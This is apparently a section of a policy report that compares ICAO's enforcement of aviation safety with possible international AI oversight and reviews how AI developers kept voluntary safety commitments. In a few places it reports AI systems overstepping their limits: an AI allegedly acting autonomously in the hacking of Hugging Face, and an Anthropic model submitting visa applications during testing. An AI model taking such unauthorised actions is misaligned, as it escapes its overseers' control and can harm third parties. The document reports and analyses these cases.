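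Neither comparison isolates the effect of the audits. Aircraft and pilot training improved over the same period, and ICAO itself gives technology part of the credit. Researchers also can't easily compare audited countries with unaudited ones, because ICAO has audited nearly all countries. Repeated audits don't guarantee progress, since more than two-fifths of the states in ICAO's comparison scored lower the second time.

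Serious problems get a faster response. ICAO issues a "significant safety concern" when a government lets an airline or another operator keep working below the minimum standards, creating an immediate risk to international aviation. ICAO stresses that it audits governments, not airlines, so the warning doesn't mean a particular aircraft is unsafe. But ICAO sends the technical details to every member state, and each can decide whether to restrict flights. These warnings are rare. ICAO's *Annual Report of the Council to the Assembly 2025* reports one issued in 2025. Zimbabwe resolved a concern about its air navigation services in August 2026, according to ATCNews' *Zimbabwe successfully resolves its International Civil Aviation Organization Significant Safety Concerns (SSC)* (2026).

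### Who can keep an airline out

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has rated foreign regulators against ICAO's standards since 1992. If a country fails, its airlines can continue their existing flights to the United States but can't add new ones, and American airlines can't sell seats on them under their own flight numbers. According to Airways, the failing countries in April 2022 included Malaysia, Mexico, Thailand and Russia. While Mexico had a failing rating, from May 2021 to September 2023, its airlines couldn't add routes to their largest foreign market, but American competitors could.

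The EU goes further and bans airlines completely. Its list had 154 airlines after the June 2026 update, 126 of them from 16 countries whose regulators the EU considers inadequate, according to the European Commission's *Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (2026). A ban can also deter passengers from using the airline outside the EU. In an EU survey, 8 percent of Europeans said they would go ahead with a booking on a listed airline, though 12 percent check the list before flying. Three-quarters trusted the EU to update the list on safety grounds, without political or economic influence.

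The EU put Kyrgyzstan's airlines on that list in October 2006 (Gate Checked, 2026) and removed them in June 2026. Shortly before the removal, the Kyrgyz regulator suspended the certificates of five local airlines, leaving seven, as part of its effort to get the ban lifted, according to ch-aviation's *EU lifts ban on Kyrgyz carriers, adds Air Express Algeria* (2026). The ban gave the regulator a reason to act against its own airlines, but it lasted almost two decades, which suggests that losing access to Europe was bearable for a country whose airlines mostly flew elsewhere.

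Private companies also put pressure on airlines. Airlines lease many of their aircraft, and a lease usually requires the airline to keep the aircraft registered, maintained and insured. Insurers usually require a valid certificate of airworthiness. If a regulator suspends the certificate, the airline can lose its insurance and breach its lease, and the owner can then take the aircraft back. ICAO doesn't have to order any of this, but the pressure works only where courts enforce the contracts.

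### Thailand's recovery

ICAO audited Thailand in January 2015 and found that its regulator had approved airlines without checking them properly. By the end of March, Japan and South Korea had blocked new and charter flights by Thai airlines, which disrupted newer airlines such as Thai AirAsia X and NokScoot. Thailand didn't fix the problem in time, and ICAO put a red flag beside its name in June. The FAA lowered Thailand's rating that December.

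Thailand's government replaced the regulator in October 2015, hired British experts and began recertifying its international airlines. In September 2017 the new regulator suspended the international flights of a dozen airlines that had not yet been recertified. ICAO removed the red flag the following month, 33 months after the audit. By then Thailand had paid for a new agency and a full round of inspections, and its airlines had lost flights and new routes.

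Foreign restrictions seem to have mattered more than the audit itself, because Thailand's weaknesses were not new and the government moved quickly only once its airlines began losing business. Tourism was also a large part of Thailand's economy. The country took much longer to regain its American rating, which the FAA restored in April 2025, more than nine years after lowering it. Thai Airways had ended its Los Angeles flights shortly before the downgrade, so no Thai airline was then flying to the United States and the country had less reason to hurry.

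In Hurd's terms, Thailand reformed partly because of coercion and partly out of self-interest. Its airlines lost existing business, but a better regulator also made them more attractive to foreign partners and passengers. The episode is weaker evidence that legitimacy mattered, though Thailand didn't dispute ICAO's right to judge it, which probably made the reforms easier to defend at home.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

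Regulators also rely on each other to approve new aircraft designs. For Boeing's aircraft, other countries had long relied heavily on the FAA, which had more experience than almost any other regulator. The FAA approved the 737 MAX in 2017 after letting Boeing employees do much of the checking on its behalf.

Two 737 MAX crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia on March 10, 2019, killed 346 people. In both, software that relied on a single faulty sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down. China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash. The EU, Britain, Australia and others followed on March 12, while the FAA insisted it had no basis for doing so. The FAA cited new satellite data and evidence from the crash site when it grounded the aircraft on March 13, after Canada had done so.

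The other regulators had deferred to the FAA because they thought it was competent and independent. Two crashes were enough to undo that trust, and the regulators didn't fully resume deferring to it. The FAA let the 737 MAX fly again in November 2020, but European regulators did their own review and waited until January 2021. Chinese airlines didn't resume passenger flights with it until January 2023, though worsening relations with the United States may have contributed to the delay.

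Suppose an AI body accepted the American regulator's approval of American models, and the regulator let a developer's own staff run most of the tests. One serious accident could destroy other countries' confidence in every certificate the regulator had issued. In aviation, China and the EU could protect themselves by keeping the 737 MAX out without waiting for the FAA, ICAO or each other. An AI treaty would remove that protection if it required every member to accept a certificate until the central body withdrew it. But governments that kept this freedom to refuse certificates might use it to block rivals' products for commercial reasons.

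### Russia's leased aircraft

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, its airlines were leasing at least 400 airliners from Western owners, according to Quadrant Chambers' *Russian Aviation*. Insurance Journal's *Bermuda Suspends Permits for Russian Planes* (2022) reported that 745 of the nearly 1,000 aircraft in the Russian fleet were registered in Bermuda. The Bermuda Civil Aviation Authority was therefore responsible for certifying them. Western sanctions cut off spare parts and forced owners to end the leases. On March 12, the Authority suspended the certificates because it could no longer be confident that the aircraft were fit to fly, according to its *International Sanctions Press Statement* (2022).

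The aircraft should then have stopped flying, and their owners should have been able to repossess them. Russia instead put them on its own register and gave them Russian certificates. It eventually transferred more than 500 aircraft, according to The Insider. Russia's aviation authority had advised airlines to stop flying foreign-leased aircraft abroad, where owners could seize them.

The Chicago Convention doesn't allow an aircraft to have two valid registrations, because each would make a different government responsible for its safety. On March 28, ICAO asked Russia to show that other countries had first removed the aircraft from their registers. ICAO records that Russia provided no such evidence, and in May ICAO concluded that there was a significant safety concern. Its Council took up the matter in June (ICAO, 2022). A 90-day deadline to end the double registration passed in September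 without a solution.

Market access still had some influence. China barred double-registered aircraft, and AVweb's *ICAO Tells Russia To Stop Registering Foreign-Owned Airliners* suggests this was why Russia asked Bermuda to remove about 450 of them from its register. Bermuda refused because only an aircraft's owner could make that request. Russian insurers later paid some Western owners for their aircraft, which made it safer to fly them abroad. Russia also failed to win reelection to ICAO's Council in October 2022.

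But the pressure didn't make Russia return the aircraft. Its airlines could earn money flying within the world's largest country, and the United States, the EU and others had already closed their airspace to them because of the war. ICAO couldn't offer to reopen those markets in return for better behavior, so Russia had little to gain by giving in, whereas Thailand knew that fixing its regulator would get its airlines back into Japan.

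Owners and insurers bore much of the cost. In June 2025 London's High Court ruled in a case about 147 aircraft and 16 engines, insured for a total of $4.7 billion, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *AerCap's $1 billion award in insurance case* (2025). The leasing company AerCap won just over $1 billion, about half what it sought. Claims Journal (2026) reported that some insurers have permission to appeal. Companies that lease computing power to foreign AI developers could face a similar loss if a government seized their chips.

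### The MH17 ruling

A missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine on July 17, 2014, killing all 298 people on board. In March 2022 Australia and the Netherlands, which had lost many citizens, brought a case against Russia before ICAO's Council. Russia walked out of the proceedings in the summer of 2024, according to Euromaidan Press's *ICAO acknowledges Russia’s responsibility for shooting down flight MH17*.

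The Council voted on May 12, 2025, that Russia had broken its obligations under international air law. ICAO (2025) described this as the Council's first decision on the merits of a dispute. The Netherlands and Australia wanted the Council to order Russia to negotiate over reparations (Government of the Netherlands, *ICAO Council*, 2025). The Council issued its formal decision on June 30, almost 11 years after the crash.

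In September 2025 Russia appealed the Council's MH17 decision to the International Court of Justice. It called the decision void and said that appealing didn't mean recognizing it, according to Australian Aviation's *Canberra slams Russia’s ‘deplorable’ MH17 appeal*. It also said the decision wasn't in force during the appeal, and the treaty supports this claim because an appeal suspends most Council decisions.

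Russia's main legal argument is that Article 89 of the Chicago Convention, which preserves states' "freedom of action" in wartime, excludes armed conflicts from the treaty and from the Council's authority (Pezzano 2026, *Can an Aggressor Invoke Article 89 of the Chicago Convention*). The Council accepted only that military operations that follow the laws of war don't violate the ban on attacking civil aircraft, so it could still condemn an attack that broke those laws. Pezzano goes further and argues that a state which starts an illegal war shouldn't be able to use that war to escape its obligations. Applying this to MH17 would be difficult, because the legal status of the fighting in 2014 is less clear than that of the 2022 invasion.

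Article 89 gives the same freedom to a state that declares a national emergency and notifies the Council. A similar clause in an AI treaty would be dangerous, because a government could invoke it during a crisis with a rival, when it would most want to ignore a limit on training.

Russia's appeal could be a small sign that it cares about the law, since a government with no respect for the court could have ignored the ruling. But the appeal also delayed any order to pay, so self-interest explains it at least as well.

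### Airlines and carbon offsets

CORSIA, a carbon scheme that ICAO adopted in 2016, requires airlines to buy credits for international flight emissions above a baseline, currently 85 percent of the 2019 level. Participation is voluntary for states through 2026. The scheme covers a route only if the countries at both ends take part, so rival airlines on the same route face the same requirement. China, India and Russia have stayed out of the voluntary phase, so flights between Paris and Beijing, for example, are exempt.

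ICAO's record so far shows that airlines will count their emissions, but not yet that they will pay for them. According to ICAO's annual report, 128 states submitted emissions data in 2025, covering 99 percent of carbon dioxide from international aviation. Airlines first had to buy credits for their 2024 emissions, in an amount equal to about 15 percent of what they emitted on covered routes. But they don't have to hand over the credits for 2024 to 2026 until January 2028. The scheme will be a better test from 2027, when it becomes mandatory for most countries with large airlines, although a state could still notify ICAO that its own practice differs from the rules.

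The EU had earlier tried to use access to its airports to make foreign airlines pay for their carbon emissions. In 2012 it included flights to and from other continents in its carbon market. China forbade its airlines to take part, and Congress passed a law that let the US government do the same. The EU suspended the rule for those flights that November. It could threaten to keep Kyrgyz airlines out, but shutting out American and Chinese airlines would have hurt European travelers and invited retaliation against European airlines. An AI body that relied on market access would also have to deal with the American and Chinese governments.

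### What could replace landing rights

Because an AI developer can serve foreign customers from its home country, the closest equivalent to landing rights would be permission to sell AI services. Governments could require banks, hospitals and other businesses to use only certified models, and tell app stores and cloud companies to stop offering uncertified ones.

Italy tried something like this in March 2023, when its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country, added privacy information and an age check, and restored the service about four weeks later. The EU's AI Act now lets the European Commission order a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model from the European market. Some individuals would get around a block with software that hides their location, but large businesses would have more to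 lose by breaking the law. Italy asked for modest changes, though, and a developer might not give up its best model for six months to keep one European market.

The strength of the threat depends on where a developer earns its money. Suppose it sells $40 billion of AI services a year, a quarter of them in countries that require the body's certificate. If it ignored a six-month delay and those countries shut it out for that time, it would lose $5 billion in sales. It would still launch if that brought in an extra $8 billion at home. If 60 percent of its sales were in those countries, it would lose $12 billion and would have reason to wait. Insurers could add to the pressure by refusing to cover businesses that use uncertified models, as they refuse to cover aircraft without valid certificates.

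Foreign data centers are more like airports. A developer with servers in Frankfurt needs Germany's permission to operate there, and German inspectors can enter the building. The developer could move the work home, but its customers might then get slower service, and some governments require companies to keep sensitive data in the country.

None of this would affect a developer that kept its most capable model for its own researchers, or a government that used one for military work. It also wouldn't help much once a developer had published a model for anyone to download. The supply of chips gives outsiders some control over private use, because a developer needs chips even if it sells nothing. But Russia's airlines kept flying foreign aircraft that had already been delivered, and a developer could likewise keep using the chips it had, unless they were designed to stop working without regular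 authorization from abroad.

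## Do AI companies keep their commitments without enforcement?

The IAEA, the WTO and ICAO deal mainly with governments, but an AI oversight body would ultimately need companies to change what they do. Frontier developers have made public promises about safety since 2023, first to the White House and then at an international summit in Seoul. Most of these promises carry no penalty for breaking them, so how well developers have kept them gives some idea of how they behave without enforcement.

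### The 2023 promises to the White House

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced eight commitments from seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, publish reports on their models' abilities, and protect the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. In the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the companies said they intended to keep these promises until regulation covered substantially the same issues. The White House set up no system for checking whether the companies kept them.

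In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and checked each one against evidence the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company on every item. They agreed 76 percent of the time, and the whole team resolved the disagreements.

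The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77. Apple came last with 13 percent, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff.

Companies scored best, at 92 percent, on helping people recognize AI-generated sound and images. That score is inflated because companies whose models produce neither could get full marks, but the eight companies whose models produce either still averaged 84 percent, more than the average for any other commitment. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, with 11 of the 16 scoring zero. The paper's abstract gives an average of 17 percent for this commitment and its results section gives 22.9 percent, but only the 17 percent figure fits the individual companies' scores.

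The table shows how many companies had published evidence of keeping some of the narrower promises.

| Promise | Companies with evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Report which uses are inappropriate | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share information with the government | 2 |
| Test for every type of risk listed | 2 |
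| Run a program to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand AI | 0 |

Companies have a commercial reason to keep a promise to report what their models can do, because those reports advertise their products. Joining a forum was also easy, and all 16 companies got the point for belonging to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, whether or not they shared useful information with it.

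These scores measure disclosure rather than conduct. The companies promised to publish reports but did not otherwise agree to make their evidence public, and a company with excellent security might withhold details to avoid helping thieves. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that for each of the three security items, at least one company found something it could safely publish. Some scores may also be too generous. Meta got credit for protecting children for partnering with a child safety group, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

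Even a high score doesn't show that the promise changed a company's behavior. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 percent, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45 percent. Both groups had more than 15 months to act, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. OpenAI, for instance, had hired outside experts to test GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, four months before it promised the White House it would do such testing. Von Stein found a similar selection effect among countries that joined the IMF's agreement on payments.

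### What companies promised in Seoul

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, developers made a promise much closer to what an oversight body would demand. They agreed to decide in advance what level of risk was intolerable and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. They also promised that by the next summit, in February 2025, they would publish safety frameworks explaining how they would do this.

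*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty companies that eventually signed had still not published a framework. The eight included all three Chinese signatories that the paper names, MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.ai. Writing a document is far easier than holding back a model, so a 60 percent compliance rate is not impressive.

The other 12 companies published frameworks, but the wording makes it hard to tell whether the companies follow them. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the 12 documents on 65 criteria, covering how each company finds, analyzes and reduces risks and who is responsible for doing so. The grades were low, which Stelling and colleagues acknowledge may be natural in a young field. But they also found many commitments too vague for an outsider to predict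 what a company would do or determine whether it had kept its word.

Outside reviewers with access to a company's records could settle some of these doubts. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) recommends that developers hire them, and notes that Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had already promised to do so. Without such reviews, critics mostly have to rely on what a company publishes and when. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the model's first safety documentation about three weeks later. Sixty British lawmakers accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, which Google denied.

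### When a broken promise can cost money

The European Union has attached penalties to similar promises. Its AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and a voluntary code of practice gives them a recognized way to show compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign any of it, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta still has to obey the Act if it offers its models in Europe, so its refusal mainly means that it must show compliance another way.

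The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more. For a company with $40 billion in sales, the maximum would be $1.2 billion. If the company stood to gain $1 billion by launching a model early, that fine would deter it only if it thought the chance of having to pay was above 83 percent. The Commission's power to order a model off the European market may therefore be a more serious threat than the fine.

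The Commission's powers to enforce the AI Act are only four months old. It took two years to fine the social network X under the EU's law on online platforms, so it is too early to judge from penalties how strictly it will enforce the AI Act. So far, the code's record mostly shows which companies were willing to sign when the law already required much of what the code contained.

California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, has smaller penalties but turns a company's own safety framework into a legal obligation. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework, issue a report with each new model, and normally tell the state about serious incidents within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

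A $1 million fine is trivial beside a launch worth $1 billion. If developers obey SB 53, they probably do so because the duties cost little, or because a violation would embarrass them and help people suing them. Plaintiffs have already cited the law in a class action against OpenAI over the hacking of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that they use it to argue that OpenAI can't excuse the breach by saying its AI acted autonomously.

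SB 53 also leaves developers to write the rules they must follow. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI treated as a high cybersecurity risk, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were meant for models that could also work on their own for long periods. This resembles the disputes over unclear rules that Chayes and Chayes describe, but here the accused company had written the rule. A developer can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

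The clearest change since these laws arrived is in what companies put in writing. Anthropic now has a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53, New York's similar RAISE Act and the EU code, alongside the voluntary policy it had followed since 2023. SB 53 requires developers to publish a framework, which eight of the Seoul signatories had failed to do voluntarily, but it covers only large developers. It doesn't require anyone to promise to pause, and less than two months after it took effect, Anthropic withdrew the best-known promise of that kind.

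### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, used "if-then" commitments. If tests showed that a model had reached a dangerous level of ability, such as being able to help someone make biological weapons, Anthropic would have to add stricter safeguards. If it couldn't do so in time, it would pause. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the pledge covered development as well as release.

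The policy had some effect. In May 2025 Anthropic activated stricter safeguards, including software that blocks requests related to chemical and biological weapons. It did so without being sure that its models had crossed the threshold. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version.

The third version, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, so they made a weak case for asking others to act. For instance, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but that didn't prove the models could help an amateur build a weapon. By the time a longer laboratory study ended, more powerful models were available. Second, governments had moved more slowly than Anthropic hoped.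 Third, one company might not be able to build some of the safeguards needed for future models. Anthropic cited research by the think tank RAND, which judged that protecting model weights from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

Anthropic could have kept the pledge on paper by defining the future safeguards so loosely that it would always meet them, but it said this would have undermined the policy's purpose. Instead it separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. It promised to publish safety goals, which it calls nonbinding, and to grade its own progress toward them. It also promised to issue risk reports every three to six months and to let outside experts review them in some circumstances. Anthropic had revised the policy three more times by late May.

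Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who explained more bluntly to TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead."

Critics replied that a promise to pause was supposed to hold in exactly that situation. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, including when deciding whether to support the company. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company "to a mast." Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, but employees had also publicly scolded people who doubted that it contained a real commitment to pause.

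Neither Mowshowitz nor Habryka thinks Anthropic should have kept the pledge just because it had made it. Habryka calls the old policy unworkable and says Anthropic was right to abandon it but should still answer for breaking its word. Mowshowitz credits the company with announcing the change before it had to choose between the pledge and a launch. The complaint is mainly that if a developer can withdraw a commitment when it becomes inconvenient, its rivals and governments have less reason to trust the next one.

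Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, answered that the company had misjudged how much governments and competitors would do by 2026, and that the new commitments to openness still mattered. That is a reasonable defense of the new policy, but in making it he conceded much of the critics' point about the old one. The previous version already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection and if Anthropic would add little to the risk. Mowshowitz thinks the new version goes much further, because he reads it as making Anthropic willing to cross such a threshold first unless other developers have explicitly agreed to hold back.

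The promise Anthropic withdrew closely resembles the one that it and 19 other companies made in Seoul, and nobody could hold Anthropic to either.

### The White House accord of September 2026

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed new voluntary commitments with President Trump. Later White House statements list xAI under its parent company, SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon had signed in 2023 but did not sign this time. The Hugging Face hack had increased public concern about safety, and Duball describes the accord as a stopgap while Congress cannot agree on legislation.

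Under the accord, each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether the models behave as intended) and give its oversight staff enough authority to stop models from hacking or entering computer systems without permission. An outside auditor is to assess the company's controls, and an independent committee of its board is to review reports on how well those controls work.

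The text set no dates, but the companies agreed on some in early December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By December 31, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place and should "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee.

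These deadlines improve on 2023 because anyone will be able to ask on January 1 whether a company has hired an auditor. But the accord sets no deadline for the auditor to finish. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight. A developer could meet the December deadline by hiring a firm to examine very little. In Downs and colleagues' terms, the accord may achieve full compliance and still have almost no depth.

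A company that breaks the accord faces no particular penalty. Trump called the agreement "morally binding," and the White House announced no way of enforcing it. Trump mentioned the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with misuse of AI. They can pursue crimes, but failing to hire an auditor is not a crime. A company that lied to customers or investors about its audits could be in more trouble under ordinary laws against deception.

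The administration's response to an incident in October hints at what might happen in practice. According to Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, a State Department spokesman said that an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during testing, and this prompted the first action by the White House task force that oversees the accord. The task force told developers to report such incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). A government that buys AI, issues export licenses and can open investigations can put pressure on a company without a formal penalty. Developers may therefore take the accord more seriously than its text requires, but they would be responding to the wishes of one administration, and those wishes can change.

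Trump also plans a 10-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Companies also keep making new promises. In December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft signed ten principles for responsible development that grew out of a meeting with King Charles III, LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

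### Cost, competitors and conviction

The simplest explanation for this record is that companies keep promises that require little sacrifice. All 16 companies in the White House study described their models' abilities, which helps sell them. Anthropic activated its stricter safeguards in 2025 at what it called "reasonable costs," then dropped its pledge to pause before keeping that pledge had required it to give up a launch. The weak scores on protecting model weights are also consistent with this explanation, because good security is expensive and slows researchers down.

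Cost doesn't explain every failure, though. Half of the 16 companies scored zero on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, which is cheap for a large company and useful to it. None had evidence of helping citizens understand AI, which they could also afford. Companies seem to neglect even cheap commitments when nobody expects to see results. An oversight body might fix this by asking for a report every six months.

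Another possibility is that companies keep promises that their rivals also keep. Anthropic's account of its decision supports this, and so does the fact that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies after Anthropic published its own. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that works on shared safety practices, averaged 74 percent in the White House study, while the other ten companies averaged 41 percent. But several members had strong safety programs before they joined, and the members' scores may reflect money more than mutual commitment, since they include the richest developers, which can afford large safety teams.

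Anthropic's explanation also suits its own interests. Any company that wants to launch a model can point to a competitor that might launch first, and outsiders can't tell whether the company would have waited if everyone else had. Nobody has yet tried the kind of agreement that would settle this, in which all the leading developers accept a significant burden and can see that the others are complying. The joining condition suggests that such an agreement could hold where a promise by one company fails, but the record of voluntary commitments can't confirm it.

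The best evidence that companies act on conviction comes from the same week as Anthropic's change of policy. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The refusal may have pleased customers and staff, but it also led the Pentagon to declare the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with military contractors. Anthropic held out despite this heavy pressure and without any assurance that its competitors would do the same. OpenAI's pause in training its most capable models is similar evidence, though OpenAI may also have feared the harm another accident would do to the company.

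Mowshowitz is more hopeful about stands like this, which a company takes at the time, than about promises of what it will do later. Anthropic's leaders appear to have cared about safety both when they adopted the pledge and when they dropped it. They dropped it partly because they had concluded that a pause by Anthropic alone would not make the world safer. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change inside the company, thinks that developers know too little to choose binding commitments wisely and may regret the ones they make. A developer that reasons this way will hold back a model it agrees is dangerous, but deferring to an oversight body would mean holding one back even when it disagrees. There is no example yet of a company doing that under any of these promises.

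## Would Washington and Beijing let an outside body govern their developers?

A developer that wanted to defer to an international body would still need its government's permission. Nearly all frontier developers are American or Chinese. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) cites a UN agency's estimate that companies from the two countries also run more than 90 percent of the data centers that other organizations use for AI work. Either government could shield its developers by staying out of the body, or by joining but never passing a law to make the body's orders binding. It could even forbid them to cooperate, as China did when the EU tried to charge Chinese airlines for their carbon emissions.

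### The bodies that exist

The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports on the evidence about AI's risks and benefits. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments, companies and researchers together for two days a year. Camelli and de Mooij describe the Dialogue as a "non-negotiating format," which means it doesn't draft treaties. The UN gave the Dialogue no new money from its regular budget. Both bodies deal only with non-military AI. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

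A network of national AI institutes does more technical work. Ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the EU, launched it in November 2024 to compare testing methods and run joint tests of models. China is not a member. Each institute has only the powers its own government gives it, and the network can't require a developer to hand over a model.

China has backed a third project, the World AI Cooperation Organization, with headquarters in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement there on July 16, 2026. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba among them, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries, but not the United States, Britain or any EU member. China is probably the only signatory with a frontier developer. According to *29 countries sign agreement on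 establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, the organization will promote cooperation and try to ensure that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair." The article mentions no power to inspect or punish anyone.

None of these bodies could order a developer to hold back a model for six months. China has therefore given up little so far by supporting the UN and the Shanghai organization, and its support doesn't show that it would admit inspectors.

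### What each government says

The Trump administration has repeatedly rejected global AI regulation. In its *AI Action Plan* of July 2025, it described a race for global dominance and told officials to counter Chinese influence in international bodies. That September, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance of AI." At a summit in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

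Trump's second objection is that slowing down would help China catch up (Sedensky 2026, *Bessent*). An agreement that visibly slowed Chinese developers too would partly answer this objection, but no agreement could satisfy someone who objects to international control itself.

China's official language is friendlier. Its *Global AI Governance Action Plan*, also from July 2025, called for common ways to test AI, threat information sharing between countries, and a leading role for the UN. In Shenzhen, President Xi Jinping urged China and the United States to coordinate against security risks and keep AI under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026). But the 2025 plan also lists respect for national sovereignty among its principles, which a government could invoke against a foreign inspector as easily as against an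 American export rule.

*Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi have both rebuffed calls from within the American tech industry to slow AI development.

### What the two have agreed with each other

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The governments then held no direct talks on AI safety until May 2026, when Trump visited Beijing and agreed to a new dialogue. aisafetychina's *China-US launch AI dialogue* describes the dialogue as a chance to end a two-year freeze.

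US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has led much of the American side of the talks, said the two governments would agree on practices to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors," according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). This is easier to agree on than limits on their own developers, because neither government wants criminals or terrorists to have the models.

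When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments set up a dialogue on AI and agreed to establish a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that their announcements matched, except that the White House called the technology "super intelligence" and the Chinese government called it AI. Neither government had said which incidents would justify a warning or what it would contain (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), the preparatory talks left out chip export controls. That removed an obvious bargain, in which China would accept checks on its data centers in return for better chips.

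Bessent put pre-release safety checks on the American agenda for the November talks. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that China's public summary didn't mention them. The US administration opposes global regulation, so its inclusion of the checks suggests that American officials object less to discussing them with Beijing than to letting an international body carry them out.

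After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Xinhua's account mentions human control of AI but no military agreement. Neither government has announced a way to check compliance, and it would be hard to devise one because software that recommends a strike to an officer can be almost identical to software that launches the strike.

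These arrangements could still be useful in an emergency, as the Moscow–Washington hotline was. They require the two governments to talk, but so far neither has let the other, or anyone else, inspect one of its developers.

### An American regulator to carry out the orders

If the United States did join an oversight body, it would need a domestic regulator with authority over developers. It has several partial candidates.

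In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on testing AI models before release. Such an order directs federal agencies, but it can't create new fines for companies, and the next president can revoke it. The order doesn't seem to have guaranteed the government access to models. Later that summer, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy wrote in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026) that companies still granted access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under nondisclosure agreements.

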